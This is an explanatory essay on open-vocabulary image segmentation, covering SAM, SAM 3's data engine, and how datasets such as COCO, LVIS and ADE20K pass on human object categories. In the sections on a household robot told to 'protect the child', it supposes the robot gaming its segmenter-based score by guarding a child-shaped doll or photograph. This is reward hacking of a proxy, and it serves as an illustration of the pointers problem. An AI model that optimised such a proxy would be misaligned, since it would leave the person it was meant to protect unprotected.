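# Open-vocabulary segmentation and the inheritance of human object categories

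## What these models do and what is in dispute

Image segmentation divides a picture into regions that correspond to the things in it. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Generalist Model*, distinguish it from related tasks by the form of the output: a classifier gives one category for the whole image, a detector also locates objects with boxes, and a segmenter labels each pixel. Older segmenters could find only the kinds of object on a list that researchers had fixed beforehand. Current ones respond to a click or a short phrase. The regions they return are mostly objects that people would name, because people drew or approved the initial training masks and wrote many of the captions. The dispute is about how much of the human way of dividing up a scene these models acquire, and whether that is enough for an AI system to act on.

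### One photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a child holding a teddy bear. The computer receives it as a grid of coloured pixels, with no objects marked. A *mask* is the set of pixels that a model or a human annotator assigns to one object. The bear's mask covers only the visible parts of the bear, so it has a gap where the child's fingers cross the bear's stomach. An annotator who outlined more than 250,000 objects worked by the rule that "An object starts where another ends" (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012, *Notes on image annotation*).

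A *promptable segmenter* is a model that returns masks in response to a click, a box, an example or a phrase. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a well-known one. A click on the child's shirt could mean the shirt or the child. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) discuss nearly this case in *Segment Anything*. They ask only for a "valid" mask, a reasonable mask for at least one of the objects the click might indicate. A model with a single output averages the candidates, so they gave SAM three outputs, which is enough for most nested cases of a whole, a part and a subpart. During training they corrected only the output closest to the annotator's mask, which left the three free to specialise. SAM gives each mask a confidence score but doesn't name the object, and in this sense it is a *class-agnostic segmenter*.

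In *open-vocabulary segmentation*, the user types any phrase they choose and the model segments whatever it names, without a fixed list of classes. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, which takes simple noun phrases. Given "teddy bear", it should return a separate mask for every teddy bear in the picture, and if the phrase applies to nothing in the picture, it should return no mask. The user can correct the result by drawing a box round an example to include or exclude, and the model then adjusts its answer for similar objects too.

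This picture shows a teddy bear and its reflection in a mirror, so the number of bears depends on whether reflections count. The 2011 annotator guidelines for PASCAL VOC, a yearly object-recognition competition, include the instruction "Do label objects in mirrors," as reproduced in Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*. Barriuso never labelled a reflection. Both practices are conventions, and neither is mistaken. A model trained on VOC's masks would tend to return two bears, while a model trained on Barriuso's would return one.

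The phrase "mirror" is also ambiguous because it may or may not include the frame, which Carion and colleagues give as an example of an unclear boundary. Annotators need a rule for clothing too. Under the VOC guidelines, close-fitting clothing, mud and snow counted as part of the person, but annotators were warned that they might have to leave out backpacks and handbags. The guidelines don't mention a bear held in someone's arms. A toy car counted as a car if it looked just like a real one but not if it was "cartoony", so a teddy bear presumably would not count as a bear.

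Rulings like these, and the kinds they apply to, make up an *object ontology*, the inventory of kinds and boundaries that a person or model uses to divide a scene into objects. Most people never write theirs down, but Carion and colleagues compiled one to help them choose training phrases. A model learns its ontology partly from masks and partly from *language supervision*, which is training on captions or phrases paired with images or image regions. SAM 3's image and text encoders, for instance, learned from 5.4 billion image-text pairs before any training on masks.

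### Boundary and membership

A segmenter can inherit from the people behind its data both where an object ends (*boundary*) and which objects a word covers (*membership*). Boundary questions include whether a mirror's frame is part of the mirror and whether a heap of toys is one object or six. Membership questions include whether a teddy bear's reflection counts as a teddy bear and whether a stool counts as a chair.

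Training data can be shaped by human object names without containing them. Mintun and colleagues suggested that their annotators outline objects they could name or describe, but did not collect the names. Human naming may therefore have influenced which regions the annotators outlined, but the masks do not record which words apply to which regions.

A model can locate a concept in an image and still judge it absent. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) examines these two abilities separately, testing SAM 3 on photographs of transparent objects. SAM 3 computes one score for whether the phrase applies anywhere in the image, and a low score suppresses every mask. The model returned a confident detection on 93% of the test images when prompted with "glass", but on only 1% with "see-through object". Wu and colleagues then looked at the model's map of the region that matches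 the phrase, before the score had any effect on it. They compared this map with the human mask by dividing the area of overlap by the combined area of the two, so that 1 is a perfect match. The result was 0.878 for "glass" and 0.840 for "see-through object". The model had located almost the same region with either phrase, but usually failed to recognise that the second one applied. In all 18 pairs of a noun and a descriptive phrase that they scored, the noun led to a confident detection more often.

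People also disagree about both matters. For one part of their benchmark, Carion and colleagues asked three annotators to mark the same images independently. They sometimes drew different borders or counted different numbers of houses or pieces of broccoli, and in one example they disagreed about whether the word "Jeep" applied.

When annotators disagree about what a phrase covers, a model trained on their masks learns to reproduce the disagreement. Suppose a share *q* of the training masks for "mirror" includes the frame and the rest leave it out, and the model gives confidence *p* to the version with the frame. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the expected penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If annotators are evenly split, the penalty is therefore lowest when the model gives each version 50% confidence. Carion and colleagues observed this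 kind of behaviour in SAM 3, which, without special treatment, tended to predict several valid but conflicting readings of a phrase. They trained two versions of the scoring component and updated only the one that came closer on each example, so that each could specialise in one reading. A further classifier picks between them. This cut overlapping masks by 15%, but the choice is still based on the annotators' labels, which may have little to do with what a particular user wants the mask for.

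Membership matters most in cases no annotator has judged. The *extension* of a word or learned concept is everything it applies to, including cases never seen in training, and no dataset can list all of it. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 has trouble with unfamiliar fine-grained concepts such as aircraft types and medical terms. They consider this kind of generalisation inherently harder than finding unnamed objects in new kinds of image, as SAM and SAM 2 had to do. So it seems quite possible that boundary carries over to new settings better than membership does.

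### From class lists to phrases

The 2011 VOC guidelines covered 20 classes, each with a line or two on what to include. They counted only tables for eating at as dining tables, and did not count wheelchairs as chairs. A model trained on these classes could identify the child in the photograph as a person, but had no category for the bear or the mirror. COCO, a later dataset with 80 categories, has one for teddy bears but none for mirrors. LVIS has about 1,200 categories. Barriuso had been naming objects without a fixed list since 2006, using an online tool called LabelMe. She usually left out objects she could not recognise or name.

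*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) traces open vocabularies back to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP could recognise categories from a written description. ViLD transferred CLIP's knowledge into a detector, and Detic widened the vocabulary further using labels for whole images. GLIP and Grounding DINO recast detection as finding the region that a phrase describes.

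SAM (2023) concentrated instead on clicks and boxes. Its designers included text prompts in the definition of the task but did not develop them fully. SAM 2 (2024) extended the clicks to video, where the model follows an object from frame to frame. SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues released on 19 November 2025, combines the two approaches by accepting phrases and example boxes as well as clicks. According to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] '샘 3.1' 꺼낸 메타, 멀티모달 승부수…비전 AI '속도·비용' 장벽 낮췄다* (2026), Meta announced SAM 3.1 on 27 March 2026. The update handles up to 16 objects in one pass and roughly doubles the speed on video. The model's categories seem to have changed little, since Wu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of accepted and rejected prompts in both versions.

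### Why a goal needs objects

Much of the interest in what segmenters inherit comes from the systems that act on their output. Language models can call SAM 3 as a tool, and Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, published in July 2026, concerns the use of the company's models in assistive robotics at the University of Pittsburgh. Some systems depend completely on the segmenter. In the pipeline of *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, SAM 3 is the only component that detects objects in the 2D image. Category information enters only through the text prompts, and every step after the mask is geometric, so if SAM 3 applies a word to the wrong thing, later steps have no category information with which to correct it.

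Suppose a household robot has the goal "protect the child". The goal is about a person in the room, but the robot has only camera images and whatever model of the scene it computes from them, so something in that model must correspond to the child. A planner predicts the results of possible actions and scores them, and it cannot score "the child is safe" unless some variable in its predictions follows what happens to the child. An obvious candidate is the region that a segmenter returns for "child", tracked over time.

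Errors in this region have different consequences. A boundary error, such as a mask that stops at the sleeve, may lead the planner to treat the child's hand as free space and move an arm through it. A membership error occurs when the word covers the wrong things. If it fails to cover a child in a dinosaur costume, the robot won't protect that child, and if it covers the reflection, the robot may protect a mirror instead of a child. The robot can also fail the child when the segmenter works as well as it ever did. If its score comes from the mask, it could do well by keeping something child-shaped in front of the camera, whatever happens to the child. The child is the *valued object*, the thing in the world that a person cares about, as distinct from its image or its label. Alignment researchers call the difficulty of making a system's goal refer to such things the pointers problem.

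### The two positions

One position is that human-labelled training has largely solved this matching problem. People drew the first masks, accepted or rejected many of the model's later proposals, and wrote captions in ordinary language, so a model could do well in training only by dividing scenes as people do. These models also segment photographs that nobody annotated, so what they learned goes beyond the examples. Engineers have also trained them with *hard negatives*, phrases that do not apply to an image but that the model is likely to accept, which moves the boundary of each learned concept closer to the human one. Cases where the model's output is uncertain, such as the mirror frame, are also unclear to people, and a click or an example can resolve them much as it would between two people. A defender of this position can add that no further test is needed. We say that someone has the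 concept of a child because they reliably pick out children in both new and familiar situations, and it is unclear why a machine that does the same should have to show anything more. On this view, the remaining errors are ordinary engineering errors, and engineers have a known method for reducing them.

The opposing position is that this training secures only agreement on labels for familiar images. Annotators could give the dataset only pixels and a word, and many different concepts fit the same finite collection of masks: a child, anything with a child's outline, anything a caption writer would call a child, or anything whose mask would get past a human checker. These concepts coincide on ordinary photographs, so success there does not show which one a model has learned. They may diverge under *distribution shift*, a difference between the images or label conventions met in use and those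 of training. A worse problem is *optimisation pressure*, which is selection or training that favours whatever raises a score computed from the segmenter's output. It will favour a doll over a child wherever the doll scores higher. More data of the same kind mostly adds examples on which the concepts already agree. On this view, a segmenter could match human masks almost perfectly and still be a poor basis for protecting anyone, because the concepts may diverge in the very situations where protection matters.

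### Evidence that bears on the choice

The disagreement is mainly about extension, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Records of how people built the datasets show which human decisions went into the masks, and so what a model could inherit from them. Ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one ingredient of training and measure the change, can show whether boundary and membership come from the same source. Comparisons with models trained without human masks or words help test whether any capable learner would find some of these objects. If so, human labels would explain less of the match with human categories than both sides assume, and the match might be more robust as a result. Comparisons with human similarity judgements test whether the model also relates objects to each other as people do.

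High benchmark scores support the optimistic position only to the extent that the test cases differ from the training data, and how often people disagree with each other limits how informative any score can be. Edited and unfamiliar images are better tests of which things a model includes in a category. Wu and colleagues cite one such test, CAFE, in which SAM 3 and other models often returned accurate masks for misleading prompts. They found the opposite error themselves with "see-through object", a correct phrase for which the model returned nothing. Experiments that optimise against a segmenter's output most closely resemble the case of the robot that benefits from a doll. These experiments may be unable to settle the theoretical question of whether a model that applied the word "child" to all and only children would thereby have the right object in its goal.

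## What the training data records show about the categories people put in

The papers that introduce segmentation datasets usually explain how the designers chose the categories, because other researchers need to know what the labels mean. This makes the papers a fairly good record of whose ideas about objects went into the data. They also describe what the designers removed, which matters here as much as what they kept, because the designers often removed the categories and cases that people found hardest to agree on.

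### Where the older class lists came from

COCO's 80 categories come from a list of 91, which was narrowed down from 272 candidates. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, took some candidates from PASCAL VOC and others from a list of the most common words for visible objects. They also asked several children between four and eight to name everything they could see, indoors and outdoors. The co-authors then scored each candidate from 1 to 5 for how common it was, how useful it would be in applications and how much variety it added. They mostly kept the high scorers, but they balanced the numbers of animals, vehicles, furniture and so on, and dropped categories for which they could not easily find 5,000 examples. They kept all the VOC classes for compatibility.

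Children suggested candidates for COCO's categories, and the researchers made the final choice. The children's suggestions fit Lin and colleagues' rule of using "entry-level" names, the ones people normally use when they describe things. COCO labels a German shepherd as a dog, not as a mammal or a German shepherd. The list also leaves out parts, such as faces and wheels, and things without clear edges, such as grass and sky. A model trained on COCO therefore learns how specifically to name objects as well as which kinds to recognize.

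In the 2014 release, 11 of the 91 categories had no masks. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were left out because they were too numerous, and blenders and hairbrushes because they were too rare. Plates were too easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were "ambiguous and difficult to label", presumably because of questions like the one about the mirror's frame. Removing these 11 was sensible for a benchmark, but the remaining categories are ones people can apply without much argument, so they make human categories look tidier than they are.

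Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, relabeled COCO's photographs with a much larger vocabulary. They started from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each with a definition, and kept only the highly concrete common nouns, about 8,800 sets. Annotators then marked objects in 10,000 COCO images and named them using autocomplete from this list. Two rounds of this and light manual editing reduced the vocabulary to 1,723 sets. In the full annotation, a name counted for an image only if two people had given it independently. Five more annotators then read the WordNet definition and judged whether it described the object.

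Halfway through the project, the researchers voted on whether each of the 1,415 categories found so far was visually consistent enough to keep, and removed about 18% of them. The finished version has 1,203 categories, according to *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022). A category that fails a test of visual consistency can still matter a great deal to people, as with heirlooms, which have almost nothing in common visually.

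LVIS also needed images in which a category definitely does not appear. To find them, Gupta and colleagues showed random images to up to five annotators and discarded an image if any of them saw the category in it. They wanted to avoid ambiguous cases and collect labels only where annotators agreed well enough. This makes the test fairer, but borderline objects tend to drop out of both the positive and the negative examples. The data therefore contain plenty of evidence about typical chairs and rooms without chairs, but much less about which borderline objects count as chairs.

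A single expert labelled the images in ADE20K. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, wanted a name for everything in each picture, and they expected a group of annotators without a fixed list to use different words for the same thing. The expert added each new kind of object to a dictionary as it came up. The dictionary grew to 3,169 entries, 476 of them for parts of objects, and a new class was still appearing about once in every 300 outlines. When the expert relabelled 61 images six months later, the two sets of labels matched on 82.4% of the pixels.

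The expert was very probably Adela Barriuso, a co-author of the ADE20K paper. The notes she published with Torralba cover her earlier work on SUN, a database that supplied some of ADE20K's images, but they show in detail how such a dictionary develops. Barriuso owned a clothes shop in Palma de Mallorca and labelled pictures when there were no customers. She had no training in computer vision. English was not her first language, so she kept notebooks of English words with their Spanish equivalents, sorted into topics such as kitchens, boats and tools, with a topic called "things" for whatever she could not classify. She described this as "making my own ontologies on the fly".

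Some of her distinctions came from translation. The Spanish words *biombo* and *mampara* both translate as "screen", which she already used for computer screens, so she settled on "folding screen" and "shower screen". Others were rules she made up and kept to. She labelled flowers in a pot "plant", but cut flowers in a jar "flowers". She labelled a cake under a transparent cover "container" because she never labelled anything behind glass, though she wasn't sure this was right. A model trained on her labels could learn to ignore cakes under covers, which would be correct according to those labels.

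### Masks without names

SA-1B, the dataset behind SAM, has 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs and no category names. Mintun and colleagues produced the masks in three stages. In the first, professional annotators clicked on objects, SAM suggested a mask, and the annotators corrected it with a brush and an eraser. They worked in order of prominence, and the researchers encouraged them to move on to the next picture once a mask took more than 30 seconds. This stage produced 4.3 million masks. In the second, SAM filled in the objects it detected with high confidence, and the annotators added 5.9 million that it had missed. In the third, SAM generated all the masks. The researchers prompted it with a 32 by 32 grid of points on each image and kept the masks that had high confidence scores and barely changed when the cut-off between object and background moved.

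The third stage produced 99.1% of all the masks, and the public dataset, SA-1B, contains only these, so no person drew any of the masks in it. Human judgement shaped SA-1B only through the model, which had learned from the annotators' 10.2 million masks what sort of region to return. The older class lists also had an influence, because the first version of SAM was trained on public segmentation datasets and the annotators began by correcting its suggestions. The 30-second limit and the instruction to start with prominent objects probably favoured conspicuous objects that were easy to outline.

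To check the automatic masks, Mintun and colleagues had professional annotators improve every mask in 500 images. In 94% of cases, the original and corrected masks overlapped by more than 90%. This is good evidence that people find the outlines acceptable. It is weaker evidence that people would have drawn them, since the annotators started from the machine's outline and edited it with the same model. The check also doesn't show whether anyone would have picked out those regions as objects.

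### SAM 3's data engine

SAM 3 needed phrases as well as masks. Carion and colleagues collected both with what they call a data engine, a process that repeatedly labels images, retrains the model and uses the better model to label more. Each image goes through these steps:

1. An AI model proposes noun phrases for things in the picture.
2. A segmenter proposes a mask for every object that each phrase covers.
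3. In *mask verification*, an annotator accepts or rejects the masks, judging both their quality and their relevance to the phrase.
4. In *exhaustivity verification*, an annotator checks whether every object that fits the phrase has a mask.
5. If any are missing, a person adds, removes or edits masks by hand, using SAM in a browser, or draws one "group" mask round small objects that are hard to separate.

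In the photograph of the child with the teddy bear and the mirror, a model proposes "teddy bear" and a segmenter outlines the bear in the child's arms. The mask passes its check. The exhaustivity check then depends on whether the annotator thinks the reflection is a teddy bear too. If so, the picture goes to someone who adds a second mask. If not, SAM 3 trains on the image with only one bear marked. Either way, the annotator's decision adds a convention about whether reflections count to the data, although nobody has to state it.

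People do much less naming here than they did for COCO or ADE20K. They mostly accept or reject phrases suggested by a machine. Accepting a phrase shows that someone found it tolerable for the object, which is a lower standard than choosing it unprompted.

The engine ran in four phases, with more of the work going to machines as it went on.

| Phase | Source of phrases | Source of proposed masks | Who checks | Data added |
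|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple captioning model and a parser | SAM 2, prompted with the output of an existing detector | People | 4.3 million image–phrase pairs |
| 2 | Later, a pipeline built on Meta's Llama models, which also proposes hard negatives | SAM 3, updated six times | People and AI verifiers | 122 million pairs |
| 3 | Also web text attached to images, and an ontology | SAM 3, retrained seven times | Mostly AI verifiers, with some human supervision in new domains | 19.5 million pairs |
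| 4 | The phase 3 process, on frames from video | SAM 3, extended to video | People concentrate on likely failures | 52,500 videos |

The first three phases give about 146 million image-phrase pairs. The resulting high-quality dataset has only 52 million masks, and a phrase that applies to an image must have at least one mask. So in well over half of the pairs, the phrase applies to nothing in the image, and SAM 3 learns from these pairs when not to apply a phrase.

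The *AI verifiers* took over much of the checking from phase 2 onwards. Carion and colleagues made them by fine-tuning Llama 3.2, a language model that also accepts images, on people's accept and reject decisions from phase 1. A verifier receives an image, a phrase and the masks, and outputs a multiple-choice rating of either mask quality or exhaustivity. Carion and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-human. The verifiers roughly doubled the rate at which the engine produced data and freed people to work on the cases that were hardest for the models.

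On new kinds of images, the mask verifier worked well without further training, but the exhaustivity verifier needed some human-labeled examples from the new domain. This may be because someone checking a mask can concentrate on one region, while someone checking for missing objects has to recognize everything in the image that the phrase covers. The result would fit the suggestion that judgments about an object's boundary carry over to new settings better than judgments about which objects belong to a category. The comparison is imperfect, though, because mask verification also involves deciding whether the mask matches the phrase.

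The verifiers seem to have learned something about human judgements that SAM 3 has not. Carion and colleagues' main score, which is out of 100, combines mask quality with accuracy about whether the phrase applies at all. In one test SAM 3 scored 54.0 alone and 62.3 when the verifiers decided whether the phrase applied and removed bad masks. People scored 72.8. Part of the gain may come from Llama's training before it was given any of the verdicts. A verifier trained in this way can also learn the annotators' shared mistakes, and it will then pass them on to the next version of SAM 3 much more consistently than the annotators did.

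Another dataset, SA-Co/SYN, has 38 million phrases and 1.4 billion masks, about 27 times as many masks as the high-quality set, and no person took part in labelling it. Nearly all of SAM 3's training masks therefore come from images that machines labelled and checked. Human decisions still shaped these masks, because people's verdicts trained the verifiers and people's corrections trained the segmenter, but it would take testing to find out whether that influence remains after so much machine labelling.

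### Which phrases get in

A captioning model applied to random photographs will mostly mention common things. To reach rarer ones, Carion and colleagues built the SA-Co ontology, based on Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit as a companion to Wikipedia. The ontology has 22.4 million entries arranged under 17 top-level categories and 72 sub-categories. They used the ontology to look for images that would widen the range of the data and, from phase 3, as a source of specialised concepts.

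The 22.4 million figure counts the entries the researchers could draw from, so its size relative to COCO's 80 categories doesn't show that the problem of coverage has gone away. Wikidata has entries for individual people, places and works as well as for kinds of thing, and its volunteers write about whatever interests them, which may not be what a household robot will find on the floor. The high-quality dataset has 4 million different phrases but fewer kinds of thing, because "cat" and "striped cat" count separately.

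Carion and colleagues limit prompts to a noun with optional modifiers. This excludes "blue", which has no noun, and "it", which doesn't name a kind. An annotator couldn't tell from either word which objects to outline. Phrases that fit the required form can still be hard to annotate. "Brand identity" may not match any part of the picture, a modifier like "large" depends on who is judging, and "mouse" could mean the animal or the device. Annotators can reject phrases that are ambiguous or that they can't connect to anything visible.

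As with COCO's mirrors, this filter removes some of the cases where people's categories differ. It also removes many descriptions that express why people value things. A parent might want a robot to be careful with "anything my daughter would miss", but no annotator could mark that in a stranger's photograph. SAM 3 can work with a language model that breaks a complicated request into simpler phrases, so it might still handle this one, but the knowledge of what the daughter would miss would have to come from somewhere other than the segmentation data.

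The ontology is also a source of hard negatives, which are phrases that nearly apply to an image but do not. An entry's neighbours in the hierarchy are good candidates. If "Siamese cat" comes under "cat", its siblings are other breeds of cat, such as the Persian. Its uncles are the kinds on the same level as "cat", such as "dog", and its cousins are the breeds under those, such as "Chihuahua". All of these would be wrong for a photograph of a Siamese cat, but a model that has not learned the breed well might accept some of them. Carion and colleagues used their ontology to add hard negatives to 15 existing datasets, and the phase 2 pipeline proposed phrases chosen to mislead the current version of SAM 3. Training with such phrases made SAM 3 much better at determining whether a phrase applies.

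When LVIS discarded disputed images, it lost information about which objects a category covers. Hard negatives supply some of that information, and anyone who defends training on human labels should want this kind of evidence.

However, a taxonomy is a limited source of negatives. A bronze cat looks like a cat, but in a taxonomy it belongs with sculptures, far from Siamese cats. Negatives taken from neighbouring entries would therefore do little to separate cats from statues of cats.

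### Statues, toys and pictures

Whether a statue of a horse counts as a horse depends on the dataset. Open Images, a Google collection of photographs from Flickr, has the most explicit rule. In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) had annotators draw boxes round objects and mark a box as a "Depiction" if it held something like a cartoon, a drawing or a statue. 5.45% of the training boxes, or about 800,000, have this mark. In one example, two busts are labelled as people and marked as depictions. A statue of a horse is therefore labelled "horse" and given the same mark. Developers can use the mark to leave such boxes out, but a model trained on the class names alone will learn that "horse" includes statues.

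Gupta and colleagues treat a toy deer as both a toy and a deer, so a detector that outputs either name is right. Under the VOC guidelines, whether a toy car counted as a car depended on how realistic it was. Barriuso's notebook lists "ceramic figure" and "drawing" as separate categories, so she presumably labeled a china dog as a figure, not a dog. For COCO, workers marked a category as present by dragging its icon onto an example, and one worker out of eight was enough to count the category as present until a later check. A bronze horse therefore probably got a mask if the workers who saw it thought of it as a horse. Whether a statue of a horse counts as a horse doesn't matter for SA-1B, because the statue's outline is a good mask whatever it is called.

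In SAM 3's data, whoever verifies the mask decides whether a depiction counts as the thing depicted, and the verifier is often a model. Carion and colleagues point out that datasets like LVIS reduce ambiguity by defining every class, which is hardly possible for 4 million phrases. The 15 external datasets in the training mix also had their own annotators, who may have followed different rules. SAM 3 has probably learned a mixture of conventions about depictions, much as it would about whether a mirror includes its frame.

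If the robot that is supposed to protect a child guards a framed photograph of the child, its segmenter has still applied the word "child" correctly under the Open Images convention. That convention suits people who search for pictures, for whom a drawing of a child is a reasonable result for "child". The Depiction mark shows that annotators can record the difference between a child and a picture of one with little effort when asked. This supports the view that such errors are fixable, provided somebody foresees the distinction before the labelling starts.

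### Whose usage the data record

Models proposed most of the phrases and outlines in SAM 3's data. People directly contributed mostly verdicts and corrections, along with Wikidata volunteers' classification and the text that web users had attached to images. The annotators who gave the verdicts followed task guidelines and judged strangers' photographs in which they had no stake.

Dataset designers also select their annotators. Lin and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave them a training task that required an outline close enough to a reference mask. Only about one in three passed. Gupta and colleagues used cases with known answers to steer work towards reliable annotators. Tests like these keep out careless workers, but they can also keep out people who sincerely disagree about where an object ends.

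Kuznetsova and colleagues found that annotators in some parts of the world drew a box round the whole arm when asked for a "human hand". The researchers attributed this to a cultural difference and dealt with it by showing annotators the arm as a common mistake before each session. The finished labels are consistent and contain no trace of the other usage. The example also counts against the idea that boundaries are the part of an object ontology that everyone shares.

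Mintun and colleagues estimated where the images in three datasets came from. North America accounts for 48.3% of COCO's images and 42.8% of those in Open Images, but only 7.7% of those in SA-1B. About half of SA-1B's images come from Europe. High-income countries supply 89.1% of COCO's images and 54.0% of SA-1B's, while low-income countries supply less than 1% in all three datasets. Where the photographs were taken determined which beds, stoves and chairs the annotators saw, though it doesn't show who the annotators were. An annotator could apply the word "stove" consistently without ever seeing a cooking fire ringed with stones, and the labels then wouldn't show whether the word covers one.

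## How training transfers the categories: designs and ablation experiments

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the data. Human categories can influence the model only by affecting this loss. A caption that mentions a mirror affects the loss differently from a mask of a mirror, so segmenters trained on different kinds of label may learn different parts of the human object ontology.

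### What a caption can teach

CLIP learned from captions alone. Radford and colleagues, who introduced it at OpenAI in 2021, trained one network to turn an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to turn a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of *N* images with their captions. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and τ for the "temperature", a learned number that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is

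loss = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption *i*. The loss falls as both approach 1.

Suppose a batch has three captions, "a child holding a teddy bear", "a child holding a toy car" and "a dog on a beach". Let their similarities to the photograph of the child with the bear, divided by τ, be 4, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 54.6/77.4, or 0.71, and this term contributes −log 0.71 = 0.35 to the loss before averaging. Training pushes each wrong caption's score down in proportion to its probability, which is 0.26 for the toy car and 0.04 for the dog. If "a red bus" with a score of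 0 replaced the toy car, the contribution would fall to 0.07, and the model would learn very little from the photograph. What CLIP learns about teddy bears therefore depends on which other captions are in the batch. Later work used hard negatives to exploit this effect deliberately.

The image enters this formula only as a single vector, so two networks that produce the same vectors for every training photograph have equal losses, even if one responds to the child's whole body and the other to the face. The captions provide no basis for preferring either network. A network can even use things outside the object, since a sink and a toothbrush are good evidence for the word "mirror".

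Captions contain some information about location. If children appear in kitchens, parks and boats, a network that responds to the background will make mistakes, and training will push it to respond to the child instead. But mirrors usually appear with their frames, and saddles with horses, so captions do little to help the network separate the objects in each pair.

### From words to regions

GroupViT, which Xu and colleagues published in 2022, changes the network so that it learns to segment images from captions, without any masks. The network cuts the image into small patches and assigns each one to the most similar of a limited number of groups. A later stage merges these into fewer, larger groups, and the network averages them into the vector that the loss compares with the caption. After training, each group takes the class name whose text vector is closest to its own. Because everything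 the caption mentions has to pass through a few groups, the network can match images to captions better if each group holds something that a caption would mention.

The captions train the model to form useful groups, but the number of groups the designers allow also affects where the edges fall. Training also doesn't push the model to separate two teddy bears that sit side by side, because both fit the same word and one group containing both can match the caption just as well. The method therefore produces a region for a kind of thing, whereas an object ontology also needs to distinguish individual objects.

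Other researchers took outlines and category labels from separate sources. A class-agnostic segmenter trained on human-made masks proposes regions. The system cuts each region out of the picture, and CLIP, which learned from human-written captions, compares the cut-out with a list of names. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP was the weak point in such a system because it had learned from whole photographs and did badly on regions with the background blanked out. They had to train it further on masked images. CLIP's difficulty with these regions would be expected if it had been using the surroundings to recognise objects.

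A third design starts with a detector. In Grounded SAM, as Wu and colleagues describe it, Grounding DINO finds boxes that match a phrase and SAM turns the boxes into masks. To compare with SAM 3, Carion and colleagues built the same kind of pipeline from SAM and OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector trained mainly on web images. In the first phase of their data engine, OWLv2 or a similar detector, FIBER, supplied the boxes that prompted SAM 2.

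SAM receives only the box in these pipelines, so the phrase can't help with the outline. If the detector puts a box round a doll for the phrase "child", SAM will outline the doll, probably very well, and the neat mask gives no sign of the mistake. For "mirror glass" and "framed mirror", the detector may return nearly the same box, and SAM has no information about which the user wanted.

### Several masks for one click

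SAM produces three outputs to deal with a version of this problem. If half the training masks for a click on the child's shirt showed only the shirt and half showed the whole child, a single output would give each pixel of the face a probability of about 0.5, which matches neither kind of mask.

With three outputs, SAM's loss for a training mask is the smallest of the three:

loss = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃)

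If the training mask covers the shirt and the three outputs have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, training corrects only the first output. If the next mask covers the child and the losses are 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0, it corrects only the second. Each output can then improve on one kind of answer without being penalized for not matching the others, so the model can learn to produce a whole, a part and a subpart. Training on a weighted average of the losses would instead move every output slightly towards every mask.

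The rule does not favor the child over the shirt. SAM ranks its masks with a separate score that estimates how well each one would overlap with an annotator's mask. Because this score reflects the quality of the outline, it can be high for both the shirt and the child. A user can choose between them by clicking again, but an automatic system needs another way to choose. In video, according to Carion and colleagues, SAM 2 follows the mask with the highest estimated overlap if no further prompt resolves the ambiguity. A robot that relied on this default could track a shirt because shirts are easier to outline.

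The two specialised scoring components in SAM 3 work on the same principle, but for phrases. Two gave the best results, and Carion and colleagues found it difficult to train more than three because they tended to collapse into the same answer. They trained these components on a frozen SAM 3, changing only the scores of the candidate objects and not their outlines. In their example, "large circular shape", the two components select different things in the same picture. Much of the ambiguity handled this way is therefore about which objects a phrase covers, whereas SAM's three masks handle ambiguity about where an object's boundary lies.

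### How SAM 3 scores an object

Most of SAM 3 is a descendant of CLIP. About 750 million of its 850 million parameters belong to an image encoder and a text encoder that first learned by the contrastive method. The detector then adds the following steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each small area.
2. The text encoder turns the phrase into vectors called *prompt tokens*. Any boxes that the user draws as examples become prompt tokens too.
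3. A *fusion encoder* combines the two, so that the vector for a patch of brown fur differs according to whether the prompt is "teddy bear" or "child".
4. A decoder applies 200 *object queries*, learned vectors that each propose one candidate object, with a box, a mask and a score.
5. One further vector, the *presence token*, produces a score for whether the phrase applies anywhere in the picture.

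*CoCo-SAM3* (2026), which adapts the model for maps with many categories, formalises its output for each phrase as a map with a value for every pixel and a single presence value for the whole image. For individual objects, the final score is a product:

P(query *i* matches the phrase) = P(query *i* matches | the phrase applies somewhere) × P(the phrase applies somewhere)

SAM 3 multiplies each query's score by a presence score and returns the mask if the product is at least 0.5. Suppose the query on the teddy bear scores 0.95 and the one on its reflection scores 0.60. If the presence score is 0.9, the products are 0.86 and 0.54, and SAM 3 returns both masks. If it is 0.8, the products are 0.76 and 0.48, and SAM 3 returns only the bear's mask. If it is 0.4, SAM 3 returns neither.

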